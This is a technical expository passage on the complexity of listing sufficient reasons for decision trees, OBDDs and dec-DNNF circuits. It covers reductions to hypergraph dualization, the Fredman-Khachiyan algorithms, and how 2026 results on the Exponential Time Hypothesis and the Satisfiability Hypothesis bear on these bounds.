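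These are also the sufficient reasons for approving 1111 under the loan rule, even though the new tree rejects 1111. The classifiers also approve different numbers of instances, five for the loan rule and three for the new tree. The sufficient reasons are the same because both decisions have the same contrastive explanations. Applying the tree-to-hypergraph translation to the new tree gives back the original hyperedges, one for each approving leaf.

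Every path in the constructed tree tests the features in the same order, so merging the tree's identical parts gives an OBDD with at most n·m tests. In the example, two of the tests of x4 are identical, and the OBDD has 8 tests.

### What the reduction establishes

An output-polynomial algorithm for listing the sufficient reasons of decision trees would also give one for dualization. To list the minimal hitting sets of a hypergraph, a program could build the tree, run the algorithm on the all-ones instance, and read each sufficient reason as a minimal hitting set. The tree is only polynomially larger than the hypergraph, and there are as many sufficient reasons as minimal hitting sets, so the total time would be polynomial in the size of the hypergraph plus the number of minimal hitting sets.

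This argument requires the lists to have equal length. The construction also relates hitting sets to the prime implicants of the function that is 1 on rejected instances, and the earlier algorithm can list all prime implicants in incremental polynomial time. But only prime implicants without negated literals correspond to minimal hitting sets. In the example above, two of the function's nine prime implicants do. The other seven, such as ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3, contain negated literals and so disagree with the all-ones instance.

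The unwanted prime implicants can be far more numerous. One example has 20 pairs of elements and 20 hyperedges, each of which omits a different pair and contains all the other elements. The minimal hitting sets are the 760 sets of two elements from different pairs. Each approved instance has the value 1 on one pair and 0 everywhere else, so fixing one feature from every pair at 0 forces rejection, and all 20 literals are needed. This gives 1,048,576 prime implicants that do not correspond to hitting sets, although the tree has at most 800 tests. Listing all prime implicants and filtering them therefore fails here, as it did for parity.

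For decision trees, the translations work in both directions and keep the lists the same length, so listing sufficient reasons and dualization are equivalent. An output-polynomial algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. The same is true of algorithms that run in incremental polynomial time or with polynomial delay, because a program can translate each item as soon as it appears.

For OBDDs, the construction shows that listing sufficient reasons is at least as hard as dualization. The translation from tree to hypergraph does not directly apply to OBDDs, because an OBDD can have exponentially many paths to the end node for the opposite decision. Dec-DNNF circuits include decision trees as a special case, so the task is at least as hard as dualization for them too.

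If dualization is hard, listing every sufficient reason is hard even for simple classifiers. The constructed tree approves only one instance per hyperedge and tests features in the same order on every path, and the instance to explain is always the one with all ones. The same hardness therefore holds for a classifier given as a plain table of the instances it approves. This is a worst-case result, and for some trees the list is easy to produce, such as when the hyperedges are disjoint pairs.

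The reduction shows that listing sufficient reasons is at least as hard as dualization, but not that dualization itself is hard. When de Colnet and Marquis published their proof in 2022, nobody knew whether dualization had an output-polynomial algorithm, so they presented the result as evidence that listing sufficient reasons was hard. Such an algorithm would have made the task efficient for decision trees, by the same equivalence. In 2026, Kobayashi and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. They note that their result applies to every listing problem for which an output-polynomial algorithm would give one for dualization. Under the same hypothesis, the construction of de Colnet and Marquis therefore rules out an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the sufficient reasons of decision trees, OBDDs or dec-DNNF circuits.

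## How hard it is to list all minimal hitting sets

The best known algorithm for dualization, from 1996, runs in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time is N to the power of a polynomial in log N, where N is the combined size of the hypergraph and the list of its minimal hitting sets. In a proof dated October 12, 2026, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that no dualization algorithm runs in time polynomial in N if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false. A slightly weaker form of the hardness result still holds, because the proof also works with a weaker assumption.

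### Checking whether a list is complete

Proofs about dualization usually concern the yes-or-no question of whether a given list of a hypergraph's minimal hitting sets is complete. An output-polynomial algorithm for dualization answers this question in polynomial time. As described earlier, a program runs the algorithm for the time it would need if the list were complete. The list is complete if the algorithm stops within that time and prints no set missing from the list.

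Conversely, a polynomial-time test for whether a list is complete can be used to find a missing set when the list is incomplete. A program goes through the elements one at a time. To check whether some missing set avoids an element v, it deletes v from every hyperedge, removes the known sets that contain v, and runs the test on what is left. If some missing set avoids v, the program leaves v out from then on. Otherwise it keeps v.

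After the program has processed the last element, the elements it kept form a missing minimal hitting set. At least one missing set is made up only of kept elements, and that set must include all of them, because the program kept an element only when every missing set still available contained it.

For applicant 1111 in the loan example, the hyperedges are {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Suppose we know only the minimal hitting set {x1, x4}. Deleting x1 from the hyperedges leaves {x4}, {x2} and {x3}. None of these is empty, so there is a minimal hitting set without x1, and we are missing it because the only set we know contains x1. The program therefore leaves x1 out. Deleting any one of x2, x3 or x4 as well would leave an empty hyperedge, which no set can hit, so the program keeps all three and returns {x2, x3, x4}.

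The search runs one test per element, so if the test takes polynomial time, dualization can be solved in incremental polynomial time. Output-polynomial and incremental polynomial time are therefore equivalent for dualization, though probably not for listing problems in general.

### The Fredman-Khachiyan algorithms

In 1996, Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published two algorithms for the completeness test, Algorithm A and Algorithm B. Algorithm A picks an element v and splits the problem into two cases:

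- For hitting sets that contain v, it deletes every hyperedge that contains v, because v already hits it, and removes v from the listed sets.
- For hitting sets without v, it removes v from every hyperedge and deletes the listed sets that contain v.

In both cases, the algorithm then drops any hyperedge that contains another and any listed set that contains another. The original list is complete exactly when the resulting list is complete in both cases, so the algorithm can apply the same procedure to each case until the problems become trivial.

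Splitting on v hardly makes the problem smaller if v occurs in only a few sets. But if the list is complete, some element must occur often. To see why, form a random set by tossing a fair coin for each element. This set either misses a hyperedge or hits them all, in which case it contains a minimal hitting set, which is on the list. The probability that it contains a given listed set of s elements is 2^(−s), and so is the probability that it misses a given hyperedge of s elements. If there are m listed sets and hyperedges in total, these m probabilities must add up to at least 1, because at least one of the events always happens. At least one probability is therefore 1/m or more, so some listed set or hyperedge has at most log2(m) elements.

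If the short set is a hyperedge, every listed set contains at least one of its elements, so one of these elements occurs in at least 1/log2(m) of the listed sets. If the short set is a listed set, the same argument gives an element that occurs in at least that fraction of the hyperedges. If there is no short set, the list is incomplete and the algorithm can stop.

In the loan example, the hyperedges have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the hitting sets on the complete list have probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, which gives a total of 1.375. With only {x1, x4} on the list, the total is 1.25, so this check alone does not detect the missing set.

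Splitting on the frequent element limits the number of cases Algorithm A must check. In one of the two cases of each split, at least a fraction 1/log2(m) of the hyperedges or of the listed sets drops out. A sequence of splits can take this shrinking case only on the order of (log N)² times before one of the two families is used up. The sequence has at most n steps, where n is the number of elements, because each step settles one element. The steps at which it takes the shrinking case determine the whole sequence, so there are at most n^(O((log N)²)) sequences. The running time is therefore N^(O((log N)²)).

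Algorithm B gets a better bound by using the result of one case to simplify the other. If v is common in both the hyperedges and the listed sets, Algorithm B splits the same way as Algorithm A. If v is rare in one of the two families, it first solves the case that keeps the many sets without v. It then divides the remaining work into many small problems, each involving only the few sets that contain v. This reduces the time to N^(O(log N / log log N)). Ignoring the constant, the exponent is 4 for N = 2^16 and 32 for N = 2^256. It grows slowly but without limit, so the bound is not polynomial.

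Implementations of both algorithms have run much faster than these bounds, which suggested that a better analysis might improve the bounds (Elbassioni, 2026, *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*).

### From a formula to a hypergraph

Kobayashi and colleagues start from 3SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has three literals. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), meaning that the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to n.

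The proof translates a formula into a hypergraph and a list of some of its minimal hitting sets, so that the list is incomplete exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast test for completeness would therefore give a fast test for satisfiability.

First, divide the variables into k blocks of at most b variables each. The hypergraph has one element for every way of assigning values to the variables of one block, so each block contributes at most 2^b elements. There are two kinds of hyperedges:

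- For each block, one hyperedge contains all the elements of that block.
- For each clause, one hyperedge contains all the elements that make some literal of the clause true.

Choosing one element from each block amounts to choosing an assignment for the whole formula. The chosen elements hit every clause's hyperedge exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. In that case, they form a minimal hitting set, because removing any one of them would leave its block's hyperedge unhit.

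However, a hitting set may contain two elements from the same block. For example, the formula p ∧ ¬p, whose clauses are shorter than three literals for simplicity, has the elements "p = 0" and "p = 1". The clause p gives the hyperedge {p = 1}, and the clause ¬p gives the hyperedge {p = 0}. The only minimal hitting set contains both elements, although the formula is unsatisfiable. Larger formulas may have a huge number of such contradictory sets, and an algorithm that uses the reduction would have to list them all.

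### Padding the hyperedges

Kobayashi and colleagues solve this problem by enlarging the hyperedges so that every contradictory minimal hitting set becomes small. A program can then find them all by testing every small set of elements.

The padding uses arithmetic modulo a prime q. Within each block, every element gets its own polynomial of degree less than t, and every hyperedge gets its own number between 0 and q − 1. The value of an element at a hyperedge is its polynomial evaluated at the hyperedge's number. Two different polynomials of degree less than t agree at at most t − 1 numbers. For example, with q = 5 and t = 2, the polynomials x + 1 and 2x agree only at x = 1.

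Next, we replace each hyperedge with q^k copies, one for each way of choosing a value for every block. Each copy contains all the elements of the original hyperedge, plus every element from each block whose value at that hyperedge differs from the value chosen for the block.

This affects the two kinds of hitting sets differently. If a set has at most one element from each block and misses an original hyperedge, it also misses the copy of that hyperedge whose chosen values match the values of the set's elements. The padding therefore changes nothing for sets with at most one element from each block, and those that hit every copy are still exactly the satisfying assignments.

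By contrast, two elements from the same block hit every copy of a hyperedge if their values for that hyperedge differ. From their block, a copy leaves out only elements with the value chosen for that block, so it contains at least one of the two. Their polynomials agree at no more than t − 1 numbers, so the two elements hit every copy of all but at most t − 1 hyperedges.

Now suppose a hitting set contains such a pair. For each of the remaining hyperedges, at most two elements of the set are enough to hit all the copies, either one element of the original hyperedge or another pair with different values. Together with the first pair, this makes at most 2 + 2(t − 1) = 2t elements. A minimal hitting set contains no other elements, so every contradictory minimal hitting set has at most 2t elements.

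A satisfying assignment gives a minimal hitting set with k elements, one for each block. All other minimal hitting sets have at most 2t elements. If k is larger than 2t, the program can list these smaller sets by brute force, and another minimal hitting set exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For example, with one variable per block, the single clause x ∨ y ∨ z gives three blocks, six elements and four hyperedges. We can choose t = 1 and q = 5, so the polynomials are constants and any two elements of a block differ at every hyperedge. Each hyperedge has 5³ = 125 copies, which makes 500 in total, although some coincide. Each of the three contradictory pairs, such as {x = 0, x = 1}, is a minimal hitting set. The others are the seven satisfying assignments, with three elements each. The brute-force list contains only the three pairs, so it is incomplete. If a formula with three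 variables were unsatisfiable, the three pairs would be the only minimal hitting sets.

### The size of the instance

This example has more copies than assignments, so a program could decide satisfiability faster by trying every assignment. The blocks have to be larger for the reduction to be useful.

The prime q must be at least as large as the number of original hyperedges, which is polynomial in n. Its logarithm is therefore proportional to log n. There are q^t polynomials of degree less than t, so blocks can have about t·log n variables, and the number of blocks is about n/(t·log n). Ignoring constants in the exponents, this gives two sizes:

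- The number of padded hyperedges is about q^k, or 2^(n/t).
- The number of candidates for the brute-force list is about (2^b)^(2t), or 2^(t²·log n).

Increasing t reduces the number of hyperedges but lengthens the list. Kobayashi and colleagues choose t to make the two exponents equal, which happens when t³ is about n/log n. Both the hypergraph and the list then have size 2^(O(n^(2/3)·(log n)^(1/3))), and a program can construct them within a time bound of the same form.

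For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the paper's parameters give t = 2 and 50 blocks of 20 variables. The hypergraph has more than 52 million elements and up to about 2^611 padded hyperedges. It is too large to build but much smaller than the 2^1000 possible assignments, and this advantage grows with the number of variables.

A polynomial-time completeness test would therefore solve 3SAT in time 2^(O(n^(2/3)·(log n)^(1/3))), and so would an output-polynomial algorithm for dualization. Either result would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the exponent grows more slowly than n. Under the hypothesis, Kobayashi and colleagues also show that no algorithm for dualization runs in time N^(o(√(log N / log log N))). The exponent in this bound is the square root of Algorithm B's, again ignoring constants. For N = 2^256, the two exponents are about 5.7 and 32.

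Kobayashi and colleagues disclose that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof. They then reconstructed and revised the argument, rewrote the exposition and verified the result. The model also drafted parts of the paper.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, 2026, and a paper by Anthropic with the same result bears that date. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

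2^(O(n·log log n / √(log n))).

This applies to formulas with any fixed number of literals per clause, and the algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Xu (许, 2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI checked its result with the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Ryan Williams then recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to help verify and explain the result. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable.

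The new exponent is only slightly smaller than n. If we ignore the constant, the factor log log n / √(log n) is 1 at n = 65,536 and doesn't fall to 1/2 until n = 2^256. As *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out, such a bound does not show whether the algorithm is faster than older ones on any input small enough to write down.

This small improvement is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it is much smaller than the improvement a fast dualization algorithm would give. For a formula with a million variables, again ignoring constants, the new algorithms take about 2^967,000 steps. A polynomial-time completeness test would reduce this to about 2^27,000.

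Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))). The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0.

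The reduction of Kobayashi and colleagues also works with this hypothesis. A polynomial-time completeness test would solve 3SAT in time exponential in about n^(2/3), and 2/3 is less than 1. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, dualization has no output-polynomial algorithm.

The numerical bound becomes slightly weaker. Brunner and colleagues prove a general theorem for transferring lower bounds from 3SAT to other problems. Applied to this reduction, their theorem rules out dualization algorithms that run in time N^(O((log N)^(1/2−ε))), for every ε > 0. The logarithm of such a running time is on the order of (log N)^(3/2−ε). Because log N is at most n^(2/3+o(1)), this is at most n^(1−2ε/3+o(1)), so the algorithm would solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

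The Satisfiability Hypothesis may turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did after 27 years. But dualization is hard even under the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(O(n^(2/3)·(log n)^(1/3))). An algorithm with exponent n^0.9 would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis but not this weaker assumption. An algorithm with exponent n^0.6 would refute both, although dualization might still be hard for other reasons.

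Results that relied more closely on the older hypotheses are no longer supported. Mary's separation of incremental polynomial time from polynomial delay, for example, assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the new algorithms also refute. The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't simply replace it, because Mary's proof adapts the reduction to hypergraphs with small hyperedges and keeps t constant. A faster listing algorithm would therefore reduce the exponent for satisfiability only by a constant factor, and the new algorithms already reduce it by more than that. Florent Capelli and Yann Strozecki had earlier separated the two guarantees under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

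The new algorithms do speed up some hitting-set problems. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) uses OpenAI's theorem to count the sets that contain exactly one element of each hyperedge. The count takes time 2^(o(r)) times a polynomial in the input length, where r is the number of elements. This differs from listing minimal hitting sets, which may contain several elements of the same hyperedge.

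### What follows for sufficient reasons

De Colnet and Marquis turn a hypergraph into a decision tree and an instance whose sufficient reasons are exactly the hypergraph's minimal hitting sets. Combined with the reduction from 3SAT, this construction shows that an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the sufficient reasons of decision trees could be used to solve 3SAT in time 2^(O(n^(2/3)·(log n)^(1/3))). If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no such algorithm exists for decision trees, OBDDs or dec-DNNF circuits.

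The numerical bound also applies to decision trees. If the hypergraph and its list have combined size N, the tree and its list of sufficient reasons have combined size at most a fixed power of N. The logarithms of the two sizes then differ by at most a constant factor, so the exponent in the running time N^(O((log N)^(1/2−ε))) changes only by a constant factor. Fredman and Khachiyan's upper bound applies too, because a program can translate the tree into a hypergraph. A program can therefore list a tree's sufficient reasons in quasi-polynomial time but, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, not in polynomial time.

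Each hard case corresponds to a decision tree that has one feature for every partial assignment of a block and approves one instance for every padded hyperedge. The tree rejects the instance to explain, which has the value 1 for every feature. Many sufficient reasons for this rejection have at most 2t features, and a program can find all of these by brute force. Any further reason has exactly k features and encodes a satisfying assignment of the formula, so an auditor who has all the short reasons would have to solve the satisfiability problem to learn whether a longer one exists.

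The length of the list does not cause the difficulty in these cases. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the complete list consists of the short reasons, of which there are at most 2^(O(n^(2/3)·(log n)^(1/3))). An output-polynomial algorithm would have to stop in time polynomial in this number, which would prove that no satisfying assignment exists.

The trees in the proof are far larger than any a bank would use. The formula with 1,000 variables gives a tree with more than 52 million features and an enormous number of tests. The result therefore does not show that any particular tree learned from data is hard to explain.

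### Why P ≠ NP is not known to be enough

Most hardness results for explanations assume only that P ≠ NP. Kobayashi and colleagues leave open whether this assumption is also enough to rule out an output-polynomial algorithm for dualization. Their reduction can't show that it is, because the hypergraph it builds is far larger than any polynomial in n. Even if P ≠ NP, there could be an algorithm that solves 3SAT in time 2^(√n), for example, and the reduction would then not rule out an output-polynomial algorithm for dualization.

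The natural class for the completeness test is coNP, which contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. Here the proof is a minimal hitting set missing from the list. The usual way to prove the test hard, assuming P ≠ NP, would be a polynomial-time reduction from a coNP-complete problem. The standard one is deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

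Suppose a polynomial-time reduction translated this problem into the completeness test. A program could then translate any formula into a hypergraph and a list of polynomial size, run Algorithm B on them, and decide in quasi-polynomial time whether the formula is satisfiable. The same would follow for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis and even the much weaker assumption that the exponent for satisfiability must be at least some positive power of n. The completeness test is therefore unlikely to be coNP-hard, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a proof from P ≠ NP may need a different approach.

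The same argument limits how small the reduction's instances can be. If a reduction produced instances of size 2^(n^c) with c < 1/2, Algorithm B would solve them in time 2^(O(n^(2c))), which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis because 2c < 1. The current reduction has an exponent of about n^(2/3). Lowering it close to n^(1/2) would raise the lower bound for dualization almost to the running time of Algorithm B.

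### Lower bounds without assumptions

Some lower bounds for particular algorithms don't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Elbassioni proves such bounds for both Fredman-Khachiyan algorithms, so they would hold even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were false.

The proof for Algorithm A uses a family of functions that starts with x1 ∨ x2. Each later function is (f ∧ f) ∨ (f ∧ f), where each f is a copy of the previous function with its own variables. Each function corresponds to a hypergraph whose elements are the variables, and the function is 1 when the variables set to 1 form a hitting set. The fifth function has 512 variables, and its hypergraph has 2^30 hyperedges and 2^31 minimal hitting sets.

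When the list is complete, Algorithm A must follow both cases at every split. Its splits therefore form a decision tree for the function, where each test checks whether an element is in the set. At the end of each path, the remaining function is constant or a single variable, so at most one more test determines its value. If every decision tree for the function is large, Algorithm A must make many calls, whichever elements it splits on.

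To show that these decision trees are large, Elbassioni writes the function as a polynomial, the sum of one product for each path that ends in a 1. Each product has a factor x for every variable that has the value 1 on the path and a factor 1 − x for every variable that has the value 0. Elbassioni then replaces every variable with the complex number z = (1 + i√3)/2. Both z and 1 − z have absolute value 1, so each product does too, and the absolute value of the sum is at most the number of these paths.

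For x1 ∨ x2, the polynomial is x1 + x2 − x1·x2. At z, it equals 2z − z², which has absolute value √3, or about 1.73, so any decision tree needs at least two paths that end in a 1. This value grows very quickly for the later functions. For the fifth function, it implies that Algorithm A makes at least 1.6 × 10^20 final calls, although the hypergraph and its list contain only about 3.2 billion sets. The number of calls on this family is N^(Ω(log N)), which is more than polynomial. The upper bound for Algorithm A on arbitrary hypergraphs is N^(O((log N)²)), so the two bounds do not match.

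This argument does not work for Algorithm B, because B uses the result of one case to avoid a full search of the other, so its calls do not form a decision tree. Elbassioni instead uses a symmetric version of the padded hypergraphs from the reduction of Kobayashi and colleagues. Whichever element Algorithm B picks at each step, it has to split such a hypergraph into many smaller copies of the same construction. It therefore makes N^(Ω(√(log N / log log N))) calls. Kobayashi and colleagues had derived the same rate for all algorithms from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whereas Elbassioni's result for Algorithm B needs no assumption.

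An older method, Berge multiplication, is also inefficient on the same hypergraphs. It adds the hyperedges one at a time and updates the list of minimal hitting sets after each. Just before the last hyperedge is added, the list can be far longer than the final one, as with the bottom-up method for sufficient reasons. One of Elbassioni's examples has about 2^217 hyperedges and at most about 2^162 minimal hitting sets, but the method has to store at least 2^431 sets before it adds the last hyperedge. Reordering the hyperedges does not help, because leaving out any one of them creates a huge number of new minimal hitting sets.

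The bound for Algorithm A also holds for variants that split on one element at a time, follow both cases, and stop only when the remaining function has a decision tree of polynomial size. The bound for Algorithm B covers only the original procedure. Both bounds count every call separately, so they do not apply to versions that store and reuse the results of earlier calls. Only the conditional result rules out completely different algorithms for dualization.

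## How the answer differs between decision trees, OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits

The hardness result for dualization applies to all three representations, but the quasi-polynomial algorithm works only for decision trees. That algorithm starts from the contrastive explanations, and a tree has at most one of these for each leaf with the opposite decision. An OBDD can have exponentially many, even for a decision with few sufficient reasons. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, listing sufficient reasons is harder for an OBDD than for a tree.

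### Few reasons, many contrastive explanations

Suppose a bank approves a loan if at least one of m guarantors has signed the contract and passed a credit check. With yi for the signature of guarantor i and zi for the check, the rule is

(y1 ∧ z1) ∨ … ∨ (ym ∧ zm).

If every feature is 1, any one guarantor is enough for approval, so the decision has m sufficient reasons. Reversing it requires changing at least one feature of every guarantor, which gives 2^m contrastive explanations. An OBDD can check the guarantors one after another with 2m tests. For 20 guarantors, the OBDD has 40 tests, and the approval has 20 sufficient reasons and 1,048,576 contrastive explanations. A decision tree for this rule needs at least 1,048,576 rejecting leaves.

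A program that first listed the contrastive explanations and then applied dualization would take exponential time to produce 20 reasons. Vladimir Gurvich and Leonid Khachiyan published a method in 1999 that builds both lists together. It applies to monotone functions, and whether a set of features forces a given decision is monotone, because a set that forces the decision still does so when features are added. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) notes that a monotone function has exactly one CNF and one disjunctive normal form without redundant parts. Here the terms of the disjunctive form are the sufficient reasons, and the clauses of the CNF are the contrastive explanations.

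Joint generation can proceed in rounds. In each round, the program looks for a set S of features that overlaps every known contrastive explanation but contains no known sufficient reason.

- If S forces the decision, the greedy algorithm shrinks it to a sufficient reason. This reason is new, because S contains no known one.
- If S does not force the decision, the features outside S can change it, and the program shrinks them to a contrastive explanation. This explanation is new, because every known one has a feature in S.
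- If no such S exists, both lists are complete.

For applicant 1111 in the loan example, suppose the program knows the reason {x1, x4} and the contrastive explanation {x4}. It may try {x4}, which does not force approval, and find the contrastive explanation {x1, x2} among the other features. Next it may try {x2, x4}, which also fails and yields {x1, x3}. The only set that shares a feature with each of the three contrastive explanations and does not contain {x1, x4} is {x2, x3, x4}. This set forces approval and is the second reason. No further S exists, so the program stops.

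Finding S is a dualization problem on the known lists, which the Fredman-Khachiyan algorithms can solve in quasi-polynomial time. Each round adds one item, so the total time is quasi-polynomial in the combined size of the two complete lists. The method also works on OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits, because it only needs to test whether a set forces the decision. But it does not control which list grows. With 20 guarantors, it may find 19 reasons first and then 524,288 contrastive explanations, all containing y20, before it finds the last reason. Even after finding all 20 reasons, it cannot stop until the list of contrastive explanations is complete.

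### Monotone functions

The guarantor rule is monotone, so its sufficient reasons are easy to list without using the contrastive explanations. When a dec-DNNF circuit represents a monotone function that approves an instance, we can fix every feature that is 0 in the instance to 0. The sufficient reasons are then all the prime implicants of the remaining function.

This works because the prime implicants of a monotone function contain no negated literals, as *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals* states. A prime implicant therefore agrees with the instance exactly when every feature in it is 1 in the instance. Fixing the features that are 0 in the instance to 0 removes every prime implicant that disagrees and creates no new ones. For applicant 1101, setting x3 to 0 turns the loan rule into x1 ∧ x4, whose only prime implicant is the only sufficient reason.

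Fixing features does not enlarge the circuit, so the earlier algorithm for prime implicants lists these reasons in incremental polynomial time. For a rejected instance, a program fixes the features that equal 1 at that value and lists the prime implicants of the opposite function. De Colnet proves that this listing also takes incremental polynomial time. If a decision tree computes a monotone function, a program can collect the reasons from its leaves in polynomial time, as described earlier.

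At first sight this contradicts the theorem that de Colnet and Marquis cite from a 2021 paper by Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues, that deciding whether a decision has a given number of reasons is NP-hard even for monotone functions. The explanation is that those functions do not come as dec-DNNF circuits. A construction by Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, shows the difference. It starts from a CNF formula with k variables and gives each variable p two features, p for "p is true" and p′ for "p is false". There is one extra feature, e. The classifier approves an instance in either of two cases:

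- Some variable has both its features at 1.
- The feature e is 1, and every clause has a literal whose feature is 1.

This classifier is monotone and approves the instance in which every feature is 1. Each of the k pairs {p, p′} is a sufficient reason. Any other reason contains at most one feature from each pair, so it must contain e and a literal from every clause, and those literals satisfy the formula. The decision therefore has more than k reasons exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

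If a polynomial-time program could turn every such classifier into a dec-DNNF circuit, we could use the circuit to list up to k + 1 prime implicants and so solve SAT in polynomial time. No such program exists unless P = NP. De Colnet also reports proofs that certain monotone CNF formulas have only exponentially large DNNF circuits, so these formulas can't be compiled in polynomial time even if P = NP.

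### Why OBDDs are harder than trees

De Colnet and Marquis prove hardness by a reduction from dualization and leave stronger results to future research. The following reduction from SAT, which is not in their paper, gives a stronger result for OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits. It changes the classifier of Huang, Cooper and colleagues so that a small OBDD can represent it.

Take a CNF formula with k variables and at least two clauses, c1 to cm. Assume that no literal occurs in every clause, since the formula would then be trivially satisfiable. Each variable again has two features, p and p′, and each clause ci has a selector si. The classifier rejects an instance if all of the following hold:

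- Exactly one selector, si, is 1.
- Every literal of the clause ci has its feature at 0.
- No variable has both its features at 1.

It approves all other instances, including the one in which every feature is 1. The sufficient reasons for this approval are of four kinds:

1. {p, p′} for each variable p.
2. {si, sj} for each pair of selectors.
3. {si, q} for each clause ci and each feature q that stands for one of its literals.
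4. Minimal sets that contain a literal from every clause, but no selector and at most one feature of each variable.

The first two kinds directly violate a condition for rejection. In the third kind, si rules out every selected clause except ci, and q rules out ci. A set without selectors leaves open which clause is selected, so unless it contains both features of a variable, it must contain a literal from every clause. Its literals then satisfy the formula. Reasons of the fourth kind therefore exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

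The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q) has seven reasons of the first three kinds and two of the fourth kind, {p, q′} and {p′, q}, which are its satisfying assignments. The unsatisfiable formula p ∧ ¬p has four reasons, all of the first three kinds.

An OBDD can test the selectors first, record which one is 1, and then test the two features of each variable in turn. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses of three literals, it needs fewer than 16 million tests. The decision has 8,011,000 reasons of the first three kinds. The reduction to dualization turned a formula of this size into a hypergraph with up to about 2^611 hyperedges.

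An output-polynomial algorithm for OBDDs could test in polynomial time whether the reasons of the first three kinds are the complete list, and so decide SAT. No output-polynomial algorithm therefore exists for OBDDs or dec-DNNF circuits unless P = NP. A quasi-polynomial algorithm would solve SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. Decision trees do have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The construction does not work for trees because the approval has exponentially many contrastive explanations, and a tree would need a rejecting leaf for each.

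Listing the contrastive explanations of an OBDD is also hard. The reduction starts from a 3SAT formula with more than three variables, whose clauses are all different and have three different variables each. It uses the same two features per variable, and the decision to explain is the approval of the instance in which every feature is 0. The classifier rejects every instance that describes a full assignment, with exactly one of each variable's two features set to 1. For each clause, it also rejects the instance in which only the three features that make the clause false are 1. It approves all other instances. A small OBDD can represent this classifier.

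Each clause gives one contrastive explanation with three features. A full assignment is another contrastive explanation only if it contains none of these three-feature sets, which means it makes no clause false. So the decision has more contrastive explanations than the formula has clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An output-polynomial algorithm for listing them would again imply P = NP.

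The difference is much smaller when a user wants a single explanation. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* measures how the difficulty of such tasks depends on properties of the classifier. The 2024 version found OBDDs "very similar" to trees once the diagram's width replaces a tree's number of approving or rejecting leaves, whichever is smaller. In the first part of an extended version, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) found that trees with one fixed feature order behave like other trees on all the tasks they studied, so a fixed order alone makes little difference. Listing is harder for OBDDs because they share nodes, which lets a small diagram have exponentially many paths.

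### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason. Necessary features, as defined earlier, occur in all of them.

A program can find the necessary features by flipping one feature at a time. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, point out that this requires only running the classifier, so it works even for neural networks. They also give algorithms that find all necessary features of a decision tree or a free binary decision diagram in linear time.

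How hard it is to test a feature's relevance depends on the representation. On a decision tree, a program can look for the feature among the contrastive explanations, as described earlier. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend this method to trees with numerical features, with a running time proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size. Huang, Cooper and colleagues prove that testing relevance is NP-hard for free binary decision diagrams.

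Capdevielle and Cifuentes describe the case of OBDDs as open. Adding a feature t to the construction with selectors settles it. The classifier now also rejects an instance if t and all selectors are 0 and no variable has both its features at 1. Reasons of the first three kinds don't change, because each contains a selector or both features of a variable. Reasons of the fourth kind must now also contain t. So t is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the classifier still has a small OBDD. Testing relevance is therefore NP-hard for OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits. It is also in NP, and so NP-complete, because a program can quickly check any proposed reason that contains the feature.

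The hardness of testing relevance does not by itself imply that listing is hard. An output-polynomial algorithm may take exponential time when the list is exponentially long, so it need not give a fast test for relevance. The proof for OBDDs works because an unsatisfiable formula yields a short list. For decision trees, by contrast, relevance is easy to test but listing is hard.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that, even for decision trees, it is NP-complete to decide whether some sufficient reason contains every feature in a given set. Counting the sufficient reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

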